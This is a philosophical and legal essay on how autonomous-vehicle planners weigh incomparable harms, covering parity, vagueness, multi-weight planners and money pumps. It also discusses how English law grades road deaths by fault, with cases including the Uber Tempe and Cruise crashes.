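If the argument works, a hard choice differs from a tie because a small advantage for one option breaks a tie but should not settle a hard choice. A planner that compares totals will always choose on the basis of such an advantage, even if the difference is only 0.01.

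### Four readings of the test

The simplest reading is that A and B are incomparable, as Raz thought careers in law and music were. The test rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good" one at a time, and if those are the only ways to compare two things, A and B cannot be compared. Incomparability would also explain why further thought does not help. Someone who chooses either career has made no mistake, because both choices are rationally permissible.

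Chang replies that people often conclude, after a hard choice, that they had most reason to take one option. If the options were incomparable, that conclusion could never be rational. Her fourth relation, parity, is meant to allow it to be rational. Two options are on a par when each is better in some respects and they are very different in kind, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she accepts that three relations are enough for lengths, weights and volumes but denies that they are enough for values.

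Chang has also argued for parity using a chain of small changes. Crowding a cyclist for a full minute is clearly worse than one hard stop, so the two kinds of harm can be compared. We can then shorten the crowding by a tenth of a second at a time. Chang thinks that such a small change cannot make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, the four-second crowding is still comparable with the hard stop, even though neither is better and they are not equal.

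Arguments of this form are risky. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. The philosopher John Broome holds that "better than" is vague in the same way as "heap". On his view, the braking is better at one end of the chain, the crowding is better at the other, and in between there is no fact about which is better until someone makes "better" more precise.

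Broome's argument concerns the edge of the supposed middle zone, in which neither option is better. If that edge were blurred, then at some durations it would be unclear whether the crowding was better but plainly false that the braking was. Broome thinks that if it is false that one option is better, but not false that the other is, then the other is better. The crowding would therefore be better at those durations, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. So a zone of incomparability or parity would need a perfectly sharp edge, at some exact fraction of a second. This is hard to believe, and treating the middle cases as vague requires no such edge.

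Chang's *Human in the Loop!* replies that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, by tightening a definition, but may not settle a hard choice that way. Flipping a coin is fine for deciding whether an odd vehicle counts as a bus, but not for deciding where to place a foster child. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the exact moment of death is vague too, and no legislator would define it by flipping a coin when so much depends on the definition. People may object to a coin flip in the foster case because of the stakes, rather than because the choice is not vague.

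The fourth reading is that one option is better, or they are equal, and the designer doesn't know which. If she can't tell which of two large jars of mixed coins holds more money, adding a penny to the first won't help her, although there is a right answer. Her failure to judge A+ better than B is therefore poor evidence that A+ isn't better, and step 3 of the argument is unproven. Wang regards this reading as a minority position among philosophers.

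Chang's dessert example is meant to answer the objection that these comparisons have a correct answer we don't know. Someone who has tasted both desserts is the authority on which tastes better to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss. That seems right for desserts, but no passenger, cyclist or engineer has the same authority over how a bruise compares with a fright, so ignorance is harder to rule out in driving. Still, those who blame ignorance have yet to explain what kind of investigation would reveal the correct weight.

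The readings lead to different advice for whoever designs the planner:

| Reading | Is there a correct weight? | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No | Allow either path |
| Parity | No | Have someone commit to one consideration |
| Vagueness | Not until someone stipulates one | Stipulate one |
| Ignorance | Yes, but nobody knows it | Investigate, and use the best estimate meanwhile |

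### Why one score cannot reveal a hard choice

Goodman applies Chang's account to machine learning. Every learning system scores results with an objective function, such as a cost or reward function. Either two scores are equal or one is larger, so the system cannot represent two options as on a par. This builds the completeness axiom into the software. Goodman concludes that Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising a single number, fails whenever a choice is hard.

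He also doubts that engineers can avoid the problem by learning values from behaviour. A person may have no preference until she chooses, in which case there is no reward function to recover from her earlier behaviour. In Wang's example, a driver who crosses a solid line to pass a van may have already preferred to cross, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have thought about it and come to prefer crossing. The recording would be the same in all three cases, and inverse reinforcement learning would treat each as evidence that crossing is better.

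Goodman infers that machines cannot, and should not, resolve hard choices. His example is the definition of fairness in hiring software. One survey he cites found more than 21 definitions, and other researchers proved that three appealing conditions generally cannot all hold at once. He thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one before the software can apply it. His argument that people should choose the definition is convincing, but it is less convincing as a limit on all machines, because it depends on the machine having only one score.

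Engineers can keep the scores separate by calculating a Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one score without doing worse on another. Moving from one option on the front to another always makes at least one score worse. A planner could treat every choice between these options as hard.

Wang shows that this would not work. Suppose one path scrapes a bollard and endangers nobody, while another spares the bollard but has a 1-in-10 chance of killing someone. Both are on the front because each is better on one count, yet the choice is easy. In Wang's own, more extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on a front.

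The front also looks the same whether two options are equal or incomparable (Wang's term is "incommensurable"). One of Wang's examples compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper might value them equally. Another might have no preference, even after a small improvement to either bundle. Both bundles are on the front for both shoppers, because neither bundle has more of each fruit.

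Improving one bundle does not make the Pareto front distinguish the shoppers. Adding an apple to the first bundle makes it 4 apples and 4 oranges. The shopper who valued the bundles equally should now take it, while the other may still be undecided. But the front contains both bundles for each shopper, as before. The shoppers differ in how they trade apples against oranges, which a Pareto front does not include.

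Some trained systems give each possible action a probability, but an even split is no better a sign of a hard choice. Wang points out that the split could equally come from a tie or from a lack of information.

Wang calls the inability of current systems to recognise hard choices the Identification Problem. It can arise even when people agree, because a panel of experts might be certain that several sets of weights are acceptable and that none is uniquely correct, while a planner that minimises one total still needs exactly one set. Wang adds that people would distrust a decision-maker who never found anything hard. The example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and who would have seemed defective if he had found the choice easy. This argument is much weaker for a braking system, which passengers value partly because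 it does not hesitate.

### Several weightings that must agree

Wang proposes a planner that uses several acceptable sets of weights and ranks one path above another only if every set produces that ranking. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person torn between two options to a jury whose members each have a consistent ranking but disagree.

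Suppose a van has broken down just after a bend. If the car stays behind it, the risk that someone will be injured is 3 in 10,000, mostly because a following driver may not stop in time. If the car crosses a solid line to get past, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but crossing has a penalty of 1. Two weights for an injury are acceptable, 2,000 and 10,000.

| Path | Penalty if an injury weighs 2,000 | Penalty if an injury weighs 10,000 |
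|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Stay behind, risk 3 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Stay behind, risk 2.9 in 10,000 | 0.58 | 2.9 |

The lower weight favours staying and the higher one favours crossing, so the planner has no overall ranking. Cutting the risk of staying to 2.9 in 10,000 changes neither result, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect. A planner with a single injury weight of 5,000 would instead score both paths at 1.5, and the same small cut would lower the penalty for staying to 1.45, breaking the tie in favour of staying.

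A large enough change in the risk of staying does lead both weightings to the same choice. Both favour staying if the risk is below 2 in 10,000 and crossing if it is above 6 in 10,000. The choice is hard only when the risk is between those levels. The two weightings also give the same answer about the 1-in-10 chance of a death, as would any other weighting that a reasonable person might propose.

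This differs from being unsure of the right weight. A planner that assigned equal probability to 2,000 and 10,000 could use the average, 6,000, and cross the line, because crossing would have a penalty of 1.6 and not crossing 1.8. Averaging makes sense if one of the weights is correct and nobody knows which. On Wang's view neither is uniquely correct, so the average is a third acceptable weight, no better justified than the other two.

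The proposal still requires designers to choose the range. Lowering the bottom weight from 2,000 to 1,500 would extend the hard cases from risks of 6 in 10,000 to nearly 7.7 in 10,000, and 2,000 is no easier to justify as an exact limit than 5,000 is as an exact weight. Broome's worry about sharp edges therefore applies here too. The range for frightening another driver would be even wider, because people agree less about how to weigh intimidation against delay, and a wider range produces more splits. But a designer can often defend the claim that 50 is too low and 10 million too high even when she couldn't defend any single number. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one set of weights.

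### No time to stop and ask

Chang agrees with Goodman that present designs leave no room for hard choices, but she wants engineers to change the designs. In her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she attributes the problem to two mistakes. The first is to pursue a value through a measurable proxy, as when a planner uses the gap in metres to represent aggression. The second is to assume that in every trade-off, either one option is better or the options are equal. She also criticises engineers who set general weights and adjust them after looking at a sample of results, as the research teams in the Knox survey did. In her view, the weights should follow from comparisons between particular options, because a consideration can matter more in one situation than in another.

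Her remedy is a system with a fourth possible output, "hard choice", which prompts it to consult people. In her main example, hiring software finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other more creative. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the software raises the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts the productive candidate first. It applies the new weight to later applicants.

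The committee may also drift, which means picking a candidate without committing to any reason for the choice. The software then records the pick but still treats similar pairs as hard. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang thinks a commitment can make an option more valuable. Predicting what the committee would decide therefore cannot replace the decision. Her team is trying to build such a system with a grant from the UK's public research funder, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

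A car behind a broken-down van cannot wait for a group of people to decide what it should do. Wang concedes that driving may involve many hard choices, and that handing them all to a human driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be very dangerous. Chang's draft likewise accepts that waiting for people may make her approach too slow for some uses, though she suspects that machines are poorly suited to areas full of hard choices anyway. That answer is difficult to apply to driving, because human drivers face the same hard choices and have no more time to consider them.

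Wang also notes that people have let ordinary software make decisions for decades without expecting it to identify the hard ones. If the car can't ask anyone, it can either pick arbitrarily or resolve the choice itself. Resolving it, in Wang's sense, would mean deliberating and coming to prefer one path, as people do when they rethink their priorities. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem, because no known technology lets a machine revise its own goals as freely as a person can. This limitation is hardly a defect in cars, since few road users would want a car to decide by itself, while driving, to give injuries less weight than before.

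The remaining option is to pick arbitrarily. Chang forbids this only on the basis of how the options relate to each other, and allows that there can be outside reasons for it, such as saving time. In a car travelling at 50 mph, that is an excellent reason. Wang goes further and considers arbitrary picking sometimes entirely appropriate, as when someone is torn between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Lack of time therefore doesn't show that every conflict has a correct weight, but it does mean the car needs a rule for acting without one.

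### Money pumps

Any such rule faces an old argument against gaps in preferences. Suppose a collector prefers a framed painting to the same painting unframed, but has no preference between either of these and a certain sculpture. He owns the framed painting. A dealer offers him the sculpture for it, and he swaps because he has no objection. The dealer then offers him the unframed painting for the sculpture, and he swaps again. He has lost the frame and gained nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a dealer could repeat such trades until the collector had nothing left.

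The same thing can happen without a dealer, because a planner chooses again in every cycle. Suppose the car is behind the van with a risk of 2.9 in 10,000. The two weightings rank the options differently, so the planner picks arbitrarily and the car pulls out across the solid line. In the next cycle the rankings differ again, and the car drops back behind the van, where it now has less room and the risk is 3 in 10,000. It has crossed the line and ended up in more danger than before. Staying behind the van would have been better on both weightings. Even ignoring the danger while the car was out, the penalty is 1.6 instead of 0.58 on the lower weight, and 4 instead of 2.9 on the higher one.

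Defenders of gaps reply that having no preference permits a swap without requiring it. The collector loses his frame only if he accepts every offer he has no objection to. He can protect himself by following the rule of never taking an option worse than one he has already given up. Once he has given up the framed painting, he refuses the unframed one. Under the same rule, the car stores the fact that it gave up a place with a risk of 2.9, so it does not drop back to a risk of 3 and finishes passing the van.

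Two cars in identical positions might now act differently because of what each did a moment earlier. Critics find this odd, but human drivers do the same all the time, and for good reason, since a driver who has started to overtake is usually safer finishing than wavering. A car could also prevent the loss just as well by keeping to one weighting until a manoeuvre is over.

These rules protect a single car, but not a whole fleet. If half the cars used an injury weight of 2,000 and half used 10,000, the fleet could avoid some injuries without crossing any more lines. Similarly, a fleet that weights lives differently at junctions and on motorways causes avoidable deaths.

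This gives designers a good reason to use the same weight in every car. It does not show that any particular weight is correct, because 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 would each avoid the waste if the whole fleet used it. The money-pump argument gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Letting people choose beforehand

At present, the company's engineers usually make the choice. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this gives engineers too much power. Chang developed her account for one person or authority weighing different values. Dobbe and colleagues apply it to groups with different interests and unequal influence, and conclude that hard choices in the design of a system are political. An earlier paper with the same main title (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) gives an example from driving. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, regularly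 published safety reports, but residents of Phoenix still complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of its test.

The 2021 paper connects the rival readings to different ways of consulting people. Developers who think a right answer exists but is unknown try to learn it by observing preferences. Those who think values are incomparable stress the right to refuse a system altogether. Those who blame imprecise language look for agreed definitions, such as formal measures of bias. Dobbe and colleagues think each group neglects something the others offer. They recommend giving people ways to object at every stage, from defining the problem to running the finished system, and keeping open the option of not building it.

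Two of the dilemmas they describe are especially relevant to cars. One is about what a system represents. If developers leave out a pedestrian's fright, nobody can later argue about its weight. The other is between exit, the power to leave a system, and voice, the power to change it. A passenger can stop using a robotaxi, but a cyclist on the same road can't leave the system without leaving the road. People who have no exit have a stronger claim to a say in the weights.

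Having a say in the weights would be more useful if people could compare results instead of abstract numbers. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues did this for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies on US records and compared them on total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled. They could then rule out the policies that others beat and leave the choice among the rest to policymakers. A car company could simulate its fleet with injury weights from 2,000 to 10,000 and publish the expected injuries, line crossings and delays for each. This would partly answer Chang's complaint, because people would judge the consequences before anyone fixed the weight.

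Once people have chosen, the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose could record the decision. Each report would list what a system optimises and why, the measures the designers considered, and what would lead them to revise the report after the system was in use. For the broken-down van, it might state that the company considered weights from 2,000 to 10,000, chose 5,000 after a public consultation, and will reconsider if rear-end injuries exceed a certain rate.

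Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use these reports. They stress the stage before deployment because, in reinforcement learning, much of the risk comes from how designers specify the task. A company can still choose a self-serving weight, but a report makes it much harder to pass that choice off as a technical detail.

Engineers could also write such decisions into a car's operational design domain, the list of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which it may drive itself. In a value-aligned version, they would specify whose interests come first in each setting and when the car must hand over control. Near a school, for example, the car might prioritise child pedestrians over passengers' time and use the highest acceptable injury weight. On a motorway, where nearly everyone at risk is in a vehicle, it might use a lower weight.

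Handovers would happen at the borders between settings, with at least a minute's warning, so the driver would never have to take over mid-manoeuvre. If the driver did not respond, the car would stop somewhere safe before the border. This works for conflicts that designers can foresee, like the broken-down van. In an unforeseen conflict, the car would still have to act on whatever weights it had, and the people it endangered would have had no say in them.

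## The case that wrongs differ by fault as well as outcome

The first three views are mostly ways of comparing outcomes: weighing harms, ranking them, or admitting that some have no correct weights. On the fourth view, the outcome is only part of a wrong. When a driver kills a pedestrian, a criminal court also considers how he was driving and what he intended, and depending on what it finds, the same death can be anything from no offence to murder.

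### One death, five results

Suppose a car hits and kills a woman crossing a street in an English town. The table gives five versions of what the driver was doing. The legal tests come from the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, which prosecutors in England and Wales use when choosing charges.

| What the driver did | Offence | What the prosecution must prove, besides causing the death | Maximum penalty |
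|---|---|---|---|
| Drove carefully, but she stepped out from behind a van | None | – | – |
| Looked down to tune the radio | Causing death by careless driving | The driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver | 5 years |
| Raced another car | Causing death by dangerous driving | The driving fell far below that standard, and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver | Life |
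| Drove at 90 mph down a crowded shopping street | Gross negligence manslaughter | The driver breached a duty of care, at a serious and obvious risk of death, so badly that it was criminal | Life |
| Aimed the car at her | Murder | The driver intended to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm | Life |

The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges, gives a maximum sentence of five years in *Causing death by careless or inconsiderate driving*. In *Causing death by dangerous driving*, the maximum is life for offences committed after 28 June 2022 and 14 years for earlier ones. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence.

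The Crown Prosecution Service reminds prosecutors that an injury or death cannot by itself turn a collision into careless driving, or careless driving into dangerous driving. Many road deaths therefore lead to no conviction. The campaign group Cycling UK (2017) counted 1,568 road deaths in England and Wales in 2015 and 298 convictions for causing death by careless or dangerous driving, or about one conviction for every five deaths. However, some of the dead were themselves the drivers at fault, and the conviction count leaves out manslaughter.

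Deliberate risk-taking is the clearest example of fault in these offences, but fault does not always depend on the driver's state of mind. Cycling UK points out that the line between careless and dangerous driving depends on how foreseeable the danger was, not on whether the driver meant to cause it. The CPS's list of dangerous driving cases includes one in which the driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake by mistake.

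Intention matters more when a driver attacks someone. If an angry driver nudges a cyclist to hurt him slightly, and he falls and dies, prosecutors may consider unlawful act manslaughter. This offence requires an intentional unlawful act that any sober and reasonable person would realise must put the victim at some risk of harm. Dangerous driving alone is not enough. If the cyclist is injured but survives, the CPS wants prosecutors to charge assault where they have a realistic prospect of conviction, because the driver used the car as a weapon.

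Tailgating can be dangerous driving if it is aggressive, but only careless driving if it is momentary or inadvertent. Flashing the headlights to force another driver out of the way can be inconsiderate driving, a separate offence that requires proof that the driver inconvenienced somebody.

Fault also determines much of the sentence within a single offence. For causing death by dangerous driving, the Sentencing Council treats the harm in every case as of the utmost seriousness, so judges set the starting point by culpability alone. That starting point is 12 years for the worst driving, such as racing, six for the middle category and three for driving that was only just dangerous.

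### Steering into a bystander

A planner that gives each death a weight of 1,000 will steer away from five people and into one, because 1,000 is less than 5,000. The philosopher John Harris argues that a person who did this might be committing a serious crime. In *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, a talk published by the University of Oxford, he describes a driver who deliberately steers into a bus queue, or into a single jaywalker, to avoid what the driver judges to be a greater harm. Harris says that in most jurisdictions this driver would be charged with murder, or at least with manslaughter or some other culpable homicide.

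The main authority in Harris's article *The Immoral Machine* (2019) is *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an English case of 1884. Two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a dying cabin boy to save themselves and a fourth survivor, and the court held that necessity was no defence to murder. The article's notes record one exception. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, which would kill the weaker twin, because otherwise both would die. But the judges confined their reasoning to that case.

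Harris attacks the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that asked people whom a driverless car should spare. In one of its scenarios, a car can hit a concrete barrier with three passengers inside, or swerve into three elderly people crossing against the signal. Harris thinks the driver should obviously hit the barrier and rely on the airbags and crumple zones, since the passengers may well survive and the pedestrians have no protection. He adds that crossing against a signal is no reason to condemn people to death without a trial.

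This is a strong objection to a car that treats any swap of one death for another as a gain, but a weaker prediction of what a court would do. A human driver who swerves in a split second may not intend to kill or seriously injure anyone, in which case the killing is not murder. Programmers have time to think, so they cannot plead panic. But they usually approve a general rule that makes a death slightly more or less likely on millions of trips, which is very different from aiming a car at a particular person.

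Harris also goes further than the law he cites, which bans killing one person to save others but does not by itself require anyone to sacrifice himself. He proposes that driverless cars should always risk themselves and their passengers rather than choose between groups of bystanders. He seems aware of how demanding this is, because he names the rule after Captain Oates, the Antarctic explorer who walked out into a blizzard to give his companions a better chance.

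### Valuing people and regretting harm

The law's categories could be a historical accident, so defenders of the fourth view also need a philosophical argument for them. Elizabeth Anderson supplies one in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that we value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a tool, admire a painting, love a friend and respect a stranger. Two goods differ in kind when it is appropriate to value them in different ways.

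A bollard is something to use, so its owner loses very little if someone promptly replaces it. A pedestrian is owed respect, which limits how other people may treat her even when they do her no damage. For Anderson, outcomes matter because the people in them matter. She would therefore object to a designer who works out how the car should treat pedestrians from a value placed on "one death". On her account, a driver who bullies a slower driver out of the way does something wrong even if that driver loses only a second.

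However, respect is hard to turn into a driving policy. Every car endangers people slightly, so respecting them cannot require avoiding all risk. Anderson's theory gives no number for how much risk is acceptable, so a designer who accepts it must still choose a following distance.

In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls goods incommensurable when we cannot line them up on a single metric without distorting our considered judgements about what those goods are. Somebody can always invent a unit for tailgating and death, but the result may misdescribe both. One sign of this is the difference between a fine and a fee. Paying a fine for dangerous driving does not buy permission to endanger people in the way that paying a parking fee buys permission to park.

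Sunstein does not conclude that choosing between such goods is irrational, and he later became a leading defender of cost-benefit analysis. A regulator can therefore hold the fourth view and still add up costs to inform a decision.

In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may feel terrible about the death, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams calls agent-regret, because he was the one who did it. Friends will rightly tell the driver that he was not to blame, yet they would think less of him if he accepted this too quickly. He may also want to make amends, even though he deserves no punishment.

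Williams thinks a blameless driver's agent-regret makes sense, because our lives include what we have done as well as what we meant to do. If only outcomes and fault mattered, it would look like a mistake, since the driver is not at fault and a bystander faces the same outcome. Some philosophers would reply that agent-regret is merely a healthy habit that makes people careful, and is no evidence of what the driver owes. But the law partly supports Williams, because it gives blameless drivers duties after a crash.

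### What a score of outcomes leaves out

Suppose a car's score depends only on outcomes. Any two drives with the same outcome must then get the same score:

if outcome(x) = outcome(y), then score(x) = score(y)

The five drives in the table have the same outcome but lead to five different legal results, so no set of weights on outcomes can distinguish between them. Designers can add terms for speed or following distance, which would separate some of the drives, but they would then have to decide how much dangerous driving equals one death. Courts do not make that comparison when they choose between offences.

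A total also leaves out who suffered the wrong. Suppose a car scrapes Alice's gate to save each of four passengers ten minutes. If the saved time is worth more than the repair, the total improves. But Alice gained none of that time, and the passengers' gain is no defence to her legal claim against whoever was at fault for the damage.

Duties after a crash disappear from the score for a different reason. A planner compares future paths, and once the car has killed someone, every path includes that death. Suppose staying at the scene blocks a lane, for a penalty of 3, while driving away has no penalty. If the death has a weight of 1,000, the totals are 1,003 for staying and 1,000 for leaving. The car leaves, and it would do so even if the weight were a million, because the weight is added to both totals.

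English law imposes these duties whether or not the driver was to blame. Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 applies when the presence of a vehicle on a road leads to an accident that injures someone else or damages another vehicle, certain animals or roadside property, even if the only damage is a scraped bollard. The driver must stop and give his details to anyone with reasonable grounds to ask. If he does not give them, he must report the accident to the police as soon as is reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours. The Sentencing Council's *Fail to stop/report road accident* (2017) lists the maximum penalty as an unlimited fine, six months in prison, or both.

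The section does not require the driver to help an injured person. But when a judge sentences someone for causing death by dangerous driving, failing to stop makes the offence more serious, and trying to help the victim can reduce the sentence. California does require drivers to give reasonable assistance to anyone injured.

Designers could and should add a large penalty for leaving the scene, partly because a driver who stays can call an ambulance, which may save a life. That future benefit cannot explain why a driver must also give his name after scraping a gate or after a death that nobody could have prevented. He owes his name to the people affected because of what has already happened.

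### Tempe, Los Angeles and San Francisco

The best-known test of these distinctions is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone.

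The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its operators. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid sudden manoeuvres in response to false alarms. People at Uber had chosen this trade-off between smooth driving and safety, which was much like a weight in a cost function.

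Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. A score of outcomes would record one death, but not the difference between negligent homicide and endangerment, or how blame should be divided between the operator and the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and the Tempe prosecution fits it well.

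The Los Angeles County case involved driver assistance, which leaves the human responsible for the driving. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

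Riad's crash killed twice as many people as the one in Tempe, yet his probation was a year shorter. The two states have different laws, so the comparison proves little about either sentence, but it illustrates how poorly the number of deaths predicts what a court will do.

The main wrong can come after the impact, as it did in a crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

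Stopping and then pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but here it was disastrous because the car had not detected the person underneath it. A human driver who had just hit someone would be expected to get out and look.

Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. The criminal charge against Cruise was for the report, not for hitting or dragging the woman. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

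The false report did not add to her injuries, so any total of the harm from that crash would have left it out. It was wrong partly because it could have led to more injuries if regulators had let the cars keep driving with the same fault. It was also wrong because the company owed the regulators, and the woman herself, the truth about what its car had done.

Companies can plan for these duties. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. By Waymo's account, the company called the emergency services, and the car moved to the side of the road and stayed there until the police let it leave. The correct response depended partly on people outside the car, who could recognise what had happened and call for help.

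### Where fault goes when nobody drives

Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for a driverless car. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a government minister can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard. This is normally expected to be the manufacturer or software developer. The principles for judging safety must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

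The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is not guilty of an offence arising from the way the car drives itself. But if the car issues a demand to take over, the user becomes responsible again once the allotted time runs out. Users remain liable for unpaid tolls, and they lose their protection if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

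A self-driving car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. To decide this, officials must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. Infractions can therefore match careless and dangerous driving, which are judged mostly on the standard of driving, but not murder or assault, which require intention. If a self-driving car forces a cyclist off the road, the infraction can be equivalent to dangerous driving but not to road rage.

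The company bears the consequences of an infraction. The minister can order it to make similar infractions less likely, which might mean changing the weights in its software. The minister can also fine the company, suspend the vehicle's authorisation, or order the company to compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. Compensation for inconvenience or annoyance could cover people whom a car has crowded or held up without touching them.

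Companies and their managers face the heaviest penalties for dishonesty about safety. Giving the minister false or misleading safety information, or withholding safety information when required to provide it, is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the original deception is guilty of it too. A report like Cruise's could fall under the five-year offence. The 14-year offence would apply only if the same danger later killed or seriously injured someone else, because the deception has to come before the injury.

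Other new offences deal with people who misuse the cars. Someone who sends out a vehicle without a driver or licensed operator can face life imprisonment if it kills someone. The same applies to a user who switches on the self-driving feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

The Act creates no offence of causing death by designing a dangerous car. If a company has told the truth and its car kills someone because of a badly chosen weight in its software, the company faces civil sanctions under the Act, and prosecutors would have to rely on the general law. The CPS guidance mentions corporate manslaughter, which covers deaths caused by how a company's senior managers organise its activities. The guidance gives drivers' working conditions and vehicle maintenance as examples. Decisions about software would be a natural addition, but prosecutors would have to persuade a court.

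Much of this did not take effect when Parliament passed the Act. *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024), the part containing the user's immunity, was marked as prospective, and in 2025 the government announced plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The company must pass the notice on to the state's motor vehicle department, which controls its permits. The notice records what the car did wrong, even when nobody was hurt, but it is not a fine and adds no points to anyone's licence.

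### Prison terms and damages as a common scale

Defenders of a single scale can object that courts also reduce unlike wrongs to numbers. Judges sentence burglars, dangerous drivers and killers to terms measured in years, and compare those terms. Civil courts award money for both deaths and scraped bollards. If courts can do this without treating the wrongs as alike, perhaps a car can too.

The objection is right that giving wrongs a common number need not imply that they are the same in kind. But in a criminal court, the judge chooses that number, the sentence, only after the jury has decided whether the driver was careless or dangerous, or whether he committed manslaughter or murder. In *Gross negligence manslaughter*, the Sentencing Council also expects the court to know which type of manslaughter it is dealing with before it sentences. A planner that adds weighted terms calculates a total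 without first classifying the wrong, and the total does not show which category applies.

The legal categories also remain distinct when maximum sentences change. The maximum for causing death by dangerous driving began at five years, rose to ten and reached 14 in 2004, according to a Court of Appeal judgment quoted by judges-juges.ca, and is now life. Throughout these changes, it remained a different offence from careless driving. On a single optimisation scale, only the weights distinguish one harm from another, so when a designer changes a weight from 5 to 14, no separate category stays the same.

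The length of a prison sentence also does not show which wrong was committed. Three years is within the guideline range for causing death by careless driving, causing death by dangerous driving, and both kinds of manslaughter. The range in the Sentencing Council's *Unlawful act manslaughter* runs from one year to 24. Lord Justice Holroyde, a member of the council, told Police Professional that some manslaughters are close to accidents while others are just short of murder, and that no sentence makes up for a life.

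Within a category, judges balance signs of high and low culpability, though the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2018) notes that the manslaughter guideline warns them against applying the factors too mechanically. The guidelines also repeatedly tell judges not to count the same factor twice, a mistake that is easy to make when adding a tailgating penalty to a cost function.

Damages are closer to a car's score, because compensation depends mainly on the loss. A widow's lost income is the same whether a careless or a dangerous driver killed her husband. But civil courts must first decide who is liable to whom, and a criminal court can consider fault separately. Even when juries express fault as a number, they are dividing responsibility for one event. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver 67 percent. Those percentages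 determine who pays for that death, but nobody could use them to weigh recklessness against damage to a bollard.

The objection still has some force, because courts judge what has already happened, while a car has to select its next action. Designers can't work out how fast a car should pass a cyclist just from knowing that manslaughter is a different kind of wrong from careless driving. But that difference is a reason to check the standard of driving separately before comparing totals, just as a court decides on the offence before the sentence.

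### Can a machine be at fault?

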